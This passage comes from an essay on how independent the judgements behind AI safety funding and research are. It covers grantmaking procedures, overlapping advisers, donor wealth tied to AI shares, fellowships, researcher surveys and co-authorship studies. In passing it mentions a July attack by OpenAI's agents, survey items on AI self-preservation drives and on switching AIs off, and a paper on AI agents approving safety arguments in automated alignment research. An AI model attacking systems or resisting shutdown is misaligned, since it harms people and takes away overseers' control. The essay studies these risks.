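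Funders can also lose the benefit of separate reviewers by making them vote. Three reviewers deciding by majority accept the unusual proposal only 22% of the time, less often than one reviewer deciding alone.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a staged procedure rather than a simple vote. In its 2026 round, which it expected to distribute $20–40 million, applicants used one form to apply to the main round and request a Speculation Grant, which is paid before the main round ends. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the speculators who decide on these requests. An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to be considered further, though a later reviewer can occasionally add an application without one.

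The fund's reviewers, called recommenders, then evaluate the remaining applications. Six sit on a Main Track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track, but all twelve can evaluate any of these applications. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws separate curves showing how much money he wants to entrust to each recommender, and software calculates the grants that would result. In 2025 he could also make final adjustments.

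A recommender with their own budget can fund a proposal that the others dislike. Suppose one recommender scores a proposal 9 and two others score it 0, while all three score a second proposal 5. If the fund averaged their scores, it would choose the second proposal, but with separate budgets, the recommender who scored the first one 9 could still fund it.

The 2025 results show the difference, because the fund also let an imaginary recommender, whose curves were the average of everyone's, allocate some of the money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the average recommender. Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of the Institute, sat on the Main Track, so the low Main Track figure may partly reflect their staying out of the decision. FAR AI, another research nonprofit, received nearly three quarters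 of its $919,000 from the average recommender, which allocated only about a tenth of the round's money.

The tracks also chose differently. Of the 88 recommendations in the announcement, 33 had money from only one of the three tracks, and nine had money from all three. These figures overstate the disagreement somewhat, since the tracks have different aims and a recommender may leave a good project to someone else who is already funding it. But they suggest that more than one judgement decides what the fund supports.

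Probably fewer than twelve separate judgements decide which agendas are funded. The three Freedom Track recommenders directed $14 million of the $34.3 million recommended, far more than the $2–4 million the fund had planned for that track. How much each recommender's opinion counts depends on Tallinn, so his view of the recommenders affects every agenda that applies.

Recommenders also have very little time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that recommenders in 2026 had more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each. He has been a recommender four times and says he always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as long, yet still felt starved for time. He describes the process as "clearly breaking down". He had also worked well beyond the required hours a year earlier, and wrote in *The Big Nonprofits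 Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025): "Substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable."

People who never speak to each other can still rely on the same heuristics, or rules of thumb. If ten busy reviewers all favor applicants whose names they know, they will all tend to miss the same unknown applicant. Mowshowitz does have some unusual preferences. He still values agent foundations and other research outside the mainstream, and in 2025 he gave low priority to training new researchers because he expected other recommenders to favor it. Guessing what others will fund is a sensible way to support a wider range of work, but if every recommender leaves the same work to the others, nobody funds it.

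The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders change from round to round, and it tells rejected applicants that different people will probably read their next application. Some recommenders do return. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names six, three of whom served again in 2025. A fourth, the writer Scott Alexander, who also runs his own grants programme, returned in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. At least six of the nine people named in 2025 weren't on the 2024 list, so a second application has some value.

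### How the Alignment Project chooses

Applicants to the Alignment Project propose work that fits the AI Security Institute's list of research areas. Successful applicants get money, access to computing and mentoring from the Institute's scientists. The expert advisory board that leads the project includes Bengio, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

Fourteen organizations, including OpenAI and Microsoft, support the Institute in this competition. If they had run fourteen separate competitions, an unusual proposal would have had fourteen chances. A single competition lets them share the cost of reviewing and offer researchers larger grants, but the backers add money rather than judgement. The number of separate judgements depends on who scores the proposals. If the board ranks all of them, a few people choose the 60 projects according to their tastes.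 If the board only sets the direction and many outside specialists score the proposals, many more people's judgements count, though the Institute's list still limits them all.

Mia Glaese of OpenAI welcomed the project, saying the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Teams chosen through a single process can still be independent of one another, but they will test the assumptions that the people running that process thought worth testing.

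### People in several roles

Bengio has contributed to two of the four alternatives to mainstream methods. He leads LawZero's work on Scientist AI, and he co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, on formal verification. He also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which funds LawZero's Scientist AI among other projects. He founded Mila, a Montreal research institute that has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

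None of this shows that Bengio influenced a decision about his own work. Funders commonly ask people to leave the room in such cases, and Scientist AI would be a strong candidate with any board. Leaving the room removes the conflict of interest, but the remaining members still know his arguments well, and a rival design by someone they have never met starts at a disadvantage. Support from several funders who all trust Bengio is weaker evidence for Scientist AI than the same support from funders who formed their opinions separately.

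Paul Christiano's positions span even more institutions. He helped invent RLHF and leads the Alignment Research Center. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he is also on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He advises the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal on understanding and steering AI systems.

The journal's eight senior editors include Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, and Kulveit, who wrote about gradual disempowerment. Its seven advisers include Krakovna, who argued for a portfolio of assumptions, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Such a mixed group is less likely to dismiss an unfamiliar approach than a group from a single school. The journal also pays its reviewers, lets people nominate themselves to review a paper and publishes a summary of the reviews. A funder with nine minutes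 per application could find these summaries very useful. But if many funders rely on them, the same two or three reviewers will affect several grants. The summaries would therefore help most if they explained the reviewers' reasons and funders read those as well as the verdict.

Oliver Habryka has the most roles on the funding side. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he has helped distribute more than $150 million in grants. The money went through Lightspeed Grants, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Tallinn's fund. These funds sometimes make the same choices. When two of them ran rounds at the same time, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded grants that Lightspeed had recommended but that speculators had already paid for. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit Habryka runs, received $1.3 million in the 2025 round. It also received grants on behalf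 of Wentworth and Lorell, whose theorem concerns when two minds share concepts.

### Money that depends on the same shares

Funders who disagree about every proposal may still run out of money at the same time if their wealth depends on AI. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic and is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Shapira was a recommender for the 2026 round. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, have much of their wealth tied to AI. The wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of AI company employees is tied to it more directly.

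The next wave of donations may add to this. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes, not just AI safety, and it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents, already runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

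Suppose a research group has three donors, and each has a 10% chance of stopping its support within two years. If their reasons are unrelated, the group has a one in 1,000 chance of losing all three. If each would stop only because of the same fall in AI shares, the chance is 10%. Chen asked several people with relevant experience how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them reported that Claude had put it at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. The 10% figure is a guess, but it is high enough for a small research group to plan for.

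AI fortunes can shrink quickly. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell its public shares after some of its main holdings fell by about 30% and its lenders demanded money. Its net assets had peaked at $45 billion, according to Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign*. The fund had borrowed heavily, so a donor who owned shares without borrowing would have lost far less.

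A crash would also hurt some agendas more than others. Companies would probably keep the staff who make their products usable, including much of their mainstream alignment staff. Researchers in agent foundations rely more on donors, and would have few other places to work if companies were also cutting jobs. ARIA's money and the C$300 million from Canada and Germany come from governments, so they depend less on share prices, though governments can also change their funding plans.

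One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash may not matter much, since money for AI safety would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. On this view, AI shares suit these donors because they are worth most when progress is fast and the danger most urgent. That is persuasive if the shares fall because progress has stalled. But Chen also mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favor of another company's model, in which case Anthropic's shareholders would lose their money while the danger remained.

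Owning the shares might also make a donor reluctant to fund work that could lower their price. This doesn't appear to have deterred Tallinn. Shapira says he wants to fund, among other things, speed limits on training runs, liability laws and a global off switch. It's harder to predict how thousands of newly rich employees will behave.

### When sharing reviewers makes sense

Shared reviewers may be good at the job. If one excellent reviewer would miss the unusual proposal 30% of the time, three funders who all consulted that person would miss it slightly less often than three funders with separate reviewers who each missed it 70% of the time, since all three of those reviewers would miss it about 34% of the time. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and seen how they turned out, and grant recipients tell it things they wouldn't publish, so other donors have good reason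 to ask its advice.

However, it's hard to tell who the excellent reviewers are. A grantmaker can learn within a few years whether a new organization hired good people and published useful work. Nobody can yet learn whether an alignment agenda works on superhuman AI, which matters most here. So a good record is evidence of skill in choosing organizations, but much weaker evidence of skill in choosing agendas.

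In a comment on lukeprog's post, Scott Alexander pointed out that Coefficient Giving says it has too few grantmakers to spend its money fast enough, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two and moves millions of dollars. He argued that if this quick method works, Coefficient Giving should copy it, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. lukeprog replied that the two funders do different jobs. As far as he knows, nearly all of the fund's grants respond to applications, while his own team increasingly identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and looks for someone to run it. He also said that specific information made him doubt some of the fund's choices, and he wondered whether people with more time would have made them.

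Funding both open applications and projects that grantmakers design themselves is useful for keeping agendas independent. Applications can bring in ideas that no grantmaker would have thought of, and grantmakers can design projects to fill gaps that no applicant has proposed to fill. Designing projects takes more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals to make room for it. If all funders made this shift, researchers with unusual ideas would have fewer places to apply.

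Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund what it knows about each applicant. Sharing facts, such as a grant that is about to be approved or a failed project, would prevent mistakes, but if the funders also shared their verdicts, two judgements would become one. Recommenders could get most of the benefit and keep their independence by settling on their own scores before discussing applicants with each other.

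### New money and new judges

Extra donors add separate judgements only if they or their advisers choose differently from existing donors. Mowshowitz expects that new donors will by default pick safe, easily explained projects or give their money to cautious intermediaries that "make correlated mistakes". Leicht, writing about political advocacy in *The Flood*, expects newly rich employees of AI companies to find only a few established groups able to take their money. As those groups grow, they gain connections and a track record, which help them raise more.

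Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, is one attempt to do better. It uses the same kind of curves as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and expected to give out about $20 million in its first round. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can take part. Donors can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose projects directly. Evaluators don't have to read every application, so they should have more time for the ones they understand. They earn 2% of the money that goes through them, which rewards attracting donors as well as judging correctly. The platform could combine many separate judgements if donors use evaluators from outside the usual circle. But Mowshowitz is one of the evaluators, and if most new donors choose him and other familiar names, they will repeat the existing funds' choices on a larger scale.

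Other new sources are smaller. Grantmaking.ai held a $1 million round, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Anyone can publish a review there, though later reviewers may follow the first evaluations they read. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on models with public weights, so it mostly supports research on mainstream models. Project Tailwind offers up to $20 million to build a new organization, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, but it belongs to Coefficient Giving.

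China has hundreds of billionaires, so it could in principle supply a fully separate set of funders. But according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work there has almost no money, partly because charities have to work under state supervision.

A funder can run a lottery without finding new judges. If a quality check passed 80% of sound but unusual proposals and a draw then funded half of those that passed, 40% would get money, compared with 30% if one typical reviewer decided. The draw would also reject half of the proposals that everyone agrees are excellent, so a funder might use it for only part of the budget. Krakovna, who suggested such a lottery in 2017, listed discussions with Tallinn among her inspirations, so at least one person who could fund a lottery has known about the idea for years.

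## Do researchers on different agendas start from the same beliefs?

Researchers on different agendas may have the same blind spots if they learned the subject from the same mentors and forums. Someone who studies a model's activations and someone who proves theorems about shutdown use very different methods, but both may have picked up the same ideas about where the danger lies before choosing a method. If one of those ideas is wrong, both agendas could suffer.

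### How beliefs spread

Many of the ideas behind alignment research come from two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists, who gathered around the forum LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning. The best-known rationalist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects any superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety research to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and say that effective altruism has heavily influenced it.

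Many newcomers now enter the field through fellowships. One of them, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), said in August 2026 that it had supported more than 630 researchers, who had co-written over 215 papers. When it had 446 fellows, it said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had helped found startups, including Apollo Research. If the 80% share has held, MATS has trained about 500 people now in the field. These figures are based on the programme's own reports. The analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 123 people who answered a 2025 alumni survey chose to take part and were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

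MATS fellows spend 12 weeks with a mentor, who may come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research or Britain's AI Security Institute. MATS provides housing and meals, so fellows also learn from one another. The program doesn't push everyone into one agenda. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one former fellow reports working on interpretability and another on "prosaic agent foundations" at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each cohort has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so most fellows learn mainly from a mentor they share with few others.

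MATS may now choose its fellows more uniformly. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, mentors' groups reviewed their own applications until summer 2026, when MATS switched to a central review. Central review can be fairer and save mentors' time, but an unusual applicant whom one mentor would have welcomed may now have to meet a common standard first.

OpenAI and Anthropic run similar safety fellowships. OpenAI's fellows have mentors from its staff and can work at Constellation, a nonprofit's office in Berkeley, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that Anthropic's fellows also have company mentors, and shared offices in Berkeley and London. The safety topics listed in that article include interpretability and the oversight of advanced models, but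 not agent foundations or formal verification.

Applicants to AI safety fellowships usually choose from projects that mentors have proposed. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes reading these project lists as an applicant and concludes that each project is a bet by the person offering it. A newcomer who would have made a different bet has to find a mentor willing to support it.

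### What alignment researchers agree on

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing models, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work such as provably safe designs.

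AE Studio recruited nearly all of its survey respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so the survey is weak evidence about alignment researchers who read neither. The company works on neglected approaches and takes the results as support for funding more of them. The answers do suggest that many researchers see gaps, but they don't show which approaches would fill them.

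The researchers predicted the community's ranking of agendas accurately but misjudged some of its other beliefs. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet they thought their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. Someone who deferred to the community's perceived view on timelines would therefore have adopted a view that most members did not hold. AE Studio, which used a language model to summarize the written answers, reports that some respondents described the community as "small, insular, and overly influenced by a few thought leaders".

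*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
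|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

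Safety researchers differ most from others in thinking that the risks are not overstated and that people can't rely on an off switch. They differ much less on whether AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation, although that idea is one of the main reasons for work on shutdown.

The averages for safety researchers seem to come from only seven people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh. Most of them came from a single Cambridge fellowship, ERA, so their agreement may partly reflect what that fellowship taught or whom it admitted.

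### What divides them

Researchers who agree that the danger is serious disagree widely about its size. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI as about 50% and Yudkowsky's as almost 100%. Dalrymple puts the chance of extinction at 5–8%. The questions weren't identical, but wording alone can't explain a difference this large.

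Researchers also disagree about the speed of progress. Soares and Garriga-Alonso, for example, disagree about a sudden jump in capabilities. This disagreement extends beyond alignment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. According to the same review, rewording a question can substantially change experts' forecasts, so apparent agreement or disagreement between two surveys may come from how the questions were worded.

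A false belief about what advanced AI will be like could do more harm than a false belief that it is dangerous, which would waste money but wouldn't make an AI less safe. The safety researchers in Field's survey leaned towards thinking that advanced AI will come from larger versions of today's models. If most researchers assume this and a different kind of system arrives first, interpretability tools and training methods developed on language models might fail together.

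Most of the field also concentrates on single models, which is a shared belief about where the danger will arise.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together, as a sign of which groups exchange ideas, rather than surveying researchers about their beliefs. They collected more than 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination by current systems. They then linked authors who had written papers together.

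One study of co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics found that 83.1% of links joined researchers in the same field. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety researchers. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random, so the separation is real but not complete. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields.

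Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections between the fields as fragile, because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but when the labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the share of paths through the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8%, and from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels. Much of the fragility therefore seems to come from a few people writing a great many papers, rather than from a divide specific to safety and ethics.

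The labels are open to question. *Whose Safety?* (2026) re-sorted 4,317 of the papers under a narrower definition. It agreed with most of the ethics labels but counted only 36.9% of the "safety" papers as either safety or ethics. Most of the rest were about system reliability or general machine learning, partly because Roytburg and Miller had included work on robustness and verification. Some of the collaboration they found within safety may therefore be among ordinary machine learning researchers.

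Neither study measures how far one alignment agenda is from another. Two agent foundations theorists who share ideas on a forum would not appear in the network unless they had also written conference papers. But the studies do suggest that many safety researchers rarely work with the people most likely to question their starting assumptions.

### Common error or common evidence?

People may share a belief because they all saw good evidence for it or because they all made the same mistake, so how strongly their agreement supports the belief depends on how they reached it.

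Suppose the odds on a yes-or-no question start even, and ten people who are each right 70% of the time all answer yes. If they judged separately, each answer multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, bringing them to (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten took their answer from one source, the odds are 7 to 3.

An observer often can't tell whether ten people who agree on a claim judged it separately or all relied on one source. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all used one source. The odds that the claim is true are then only about 3 to 1. Ten separate judges would all say yes to a true claim just 2.8% of the time, whereas people who repeat one source always agree, so unanimity is evidence of a common source. Even a 1% chance of a common source lowers the odds to about 12 to 1.

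A dissenter can make agreement among the others more convincing. Suppose nine people say yes and one says no, and either everyone copied or nobody did. The dissent shows that nobody copied, so the odds that "yes" is correct are about 880 to 1, far better than if all ten had said yes. In real groups, nine people could copy one another while the tenth thinks alone. But alignment researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk, which is some evidence that they don't simply repeat one another and gives a little more weight to what they do agree on.

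Relying on one source is also less worrying if people check it. Suppose the source is an argument with a 70% chance of being sound, and ten people examine it independently, each with a 30% chance of noticing a flaw if it has one. If none of them finds a flaw, the probability that the argument is sound rises to about 99%, even though all ten share the same evidence. But if their training had taught them all to overlook the same flaw, ten checks would be no more informative than one.

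*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and planted faults, and must judge how relevant the results are. The researchers' errors can be correlated because they share biases and their studies share assumptions. The paper's main concern is AI agents that take over alignment research, because approval of a safety argument by ten copies of one model may be little better than approval by one reader, even if none of the copies is trying to deceive anyone.

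A belief can also become more common among researchers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 newcomers think alignment is hard and 50 think it is fairly easy. Each year 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave the field, because people who think a problem is easy have less reason to stay. After five years about 30 of the first group and 8 of the second remain, so 78% of those still in the field think alignment is hard. Garriga-Alonso left a safety job partly because he had become optimistic, and a survey of current safety staff would not include him.

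Selection also makes one of Field's main results hard to interpret. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Many respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on; 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term. Field infers that safety advocates should begin by explaining such concepts. But people who find the early arguments weak may stop reading, so their lack of concern could just as easily be the cause of their lack of knowledge.

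Temperament, as well as evidence, may influence which agenda researchers favor. In AE Studio's data, researchers who valued the future less relative to the present were slightly keener on theoretical work. The correlation was 0.19, which explains under 4% of the variation, and it could be chance because AE Studio was exploring many relationships at once.

Evidence from outside the community helps most. Field cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of machine learning authors, in which roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Over three quarters of respondents to Field's own survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Outsiders therefore give some support to the general claim that the risk deserves attention, but much less to specific claims, such as that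 people won't be able to turn a dangerous AI off.

### Three theorists and one problem

Wentworth, whose theorem with Lorell concerns when two minds must share concepts, said in an interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He compared this to convergent evolution, because they had come from "extremely different directions". A forum participant later quoted the remark as a reason not to push researchers towards different approaches just for variety.

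The three theorists had different methods. Christiano had worked on training models with human feedback, while Garrabrant studied the mathematics of agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If theorists with such different backgrounds find their problems all reduce to the same question, that question is probably important, but their agreement on its importance is weaker evidence for any particular answer.

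Suppose half of all serious theorists would reach this problem if it were central to alignment, and a tenth would if it were not. Three theorists reaching it independently would then multiply the odds that it is central by 5³, or 125. If one had found it and the other two had taken it up after reading his work, the odds would rise only fivefold.

Their routes were probably only partly independent. All three belonged to a small field, published on the same forum and could read one another's work, and the field already had a common vocabulary for the ways an AI's concepts might differ from a person's. Similarly, squid and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, but both inherited light-sensitive cells and some of the genes that control eye development from a common ancestor. The eyes are still evidence that the design works, despite this shared starting point.

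Wentworth's example also leaves out the theorists who worked on other problems. If there were 30 serious theorists and only these three reached the problem, that would be a tenth of them, exactly the share we would expect in his example if the problem is not central. Others have chosen different questions. Kosoy has worked on learning algorithms, for example, and Thornley on shutdown. To judge the convergence properly, someone would have to list the theorists first, then count how many reached the problem and record what each had read beforehand.

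In the same interview, Wentworth said that people tend to adopt similar views the longer they work in the field. He thinks they are learning what the real obstacles are, but the people who disagree may instead be leaving. Researchers could test these explanations by recording newcomers' views and following them for years, including those who leave. If people who left but kept up with the evidence moved in the same direction as those who stayed, learning would be the better explanation.

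### Critics outside and inside

The strongest outside challenge to the shared beliefs comes from AI ethics. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that concentrating on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from the harms AI already causes, often to marginalized people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also calls for considering other uses of the resources that go to alignment.

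Alignment researchers can reply that they don't consider the catastrophe unlikely, and that even a 5% risk of extinction would justify a great deal of work. This reply answers the argument only for people who accept the estimate, which is the belief in dispute. Some engineers complain in turn that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think each side has something the other lacks. They propose joint tests, such as checking whether a model both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly, and conferences where reviewers from both fields judge the same papers.

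Having both ethicists and alignment researchers review work would help alignment even if the ethicists were wrong about the size of the risk. Ethicists tend to look for the cause of a failure in institutions and data instead of in an AI's objective, so they could notice problems that alignment researchers have learned to ignore. But reviewers who thought the whole subject was a distraction might reject good work along with bad, so mixed review would work best if each group had to explain its objections in terms the other could test.

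Some critics inside the effective altruism community also want more varied worldviews. One of them argues that interpretability, formal verification and monitoring all come from an "instrumental" outlook, in which AI is a tool to be controlled. Researchers with a "relational" outlook would ask how to raise systems that care about people, and would value knowledge gained through participation. As an example, the critic cites a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. That model was as capable as one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, and less biased.

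The example shows that outsiders can improve the principles a model learns, but not that training will make a powerful model hold to them. A new worldview helps more if it also suggests a new way to check whether a model cares about people or has only learned to seem caring.

One forum commenter argued that, with little time left, five to seven conceptual approaches are probably enough, and that researchers should develop the existing ones until they are usable. An early organizer of MATS replied that there was some chance the field would need something radically new. Whether seven approaches would be enough depends on how much their starting beliefs overlap.

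An older complaint is that most alignment groups follow either Yudkowsky or Christiano and have much in common with others in their camp. A reader objected that agent foundations and interpretability look wildly different, and the critic conceded much of the point. The critic also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had kept some of its research private, partly for safety, so outsiders often couldn't tell which ideas it had tried or why they had failed. They could repeat its mistakes or take its pessimism on trust. The critic suggested publishing more detailed accounts of the failures, where that is safe, so that newcomers could check the reasons for themselves.
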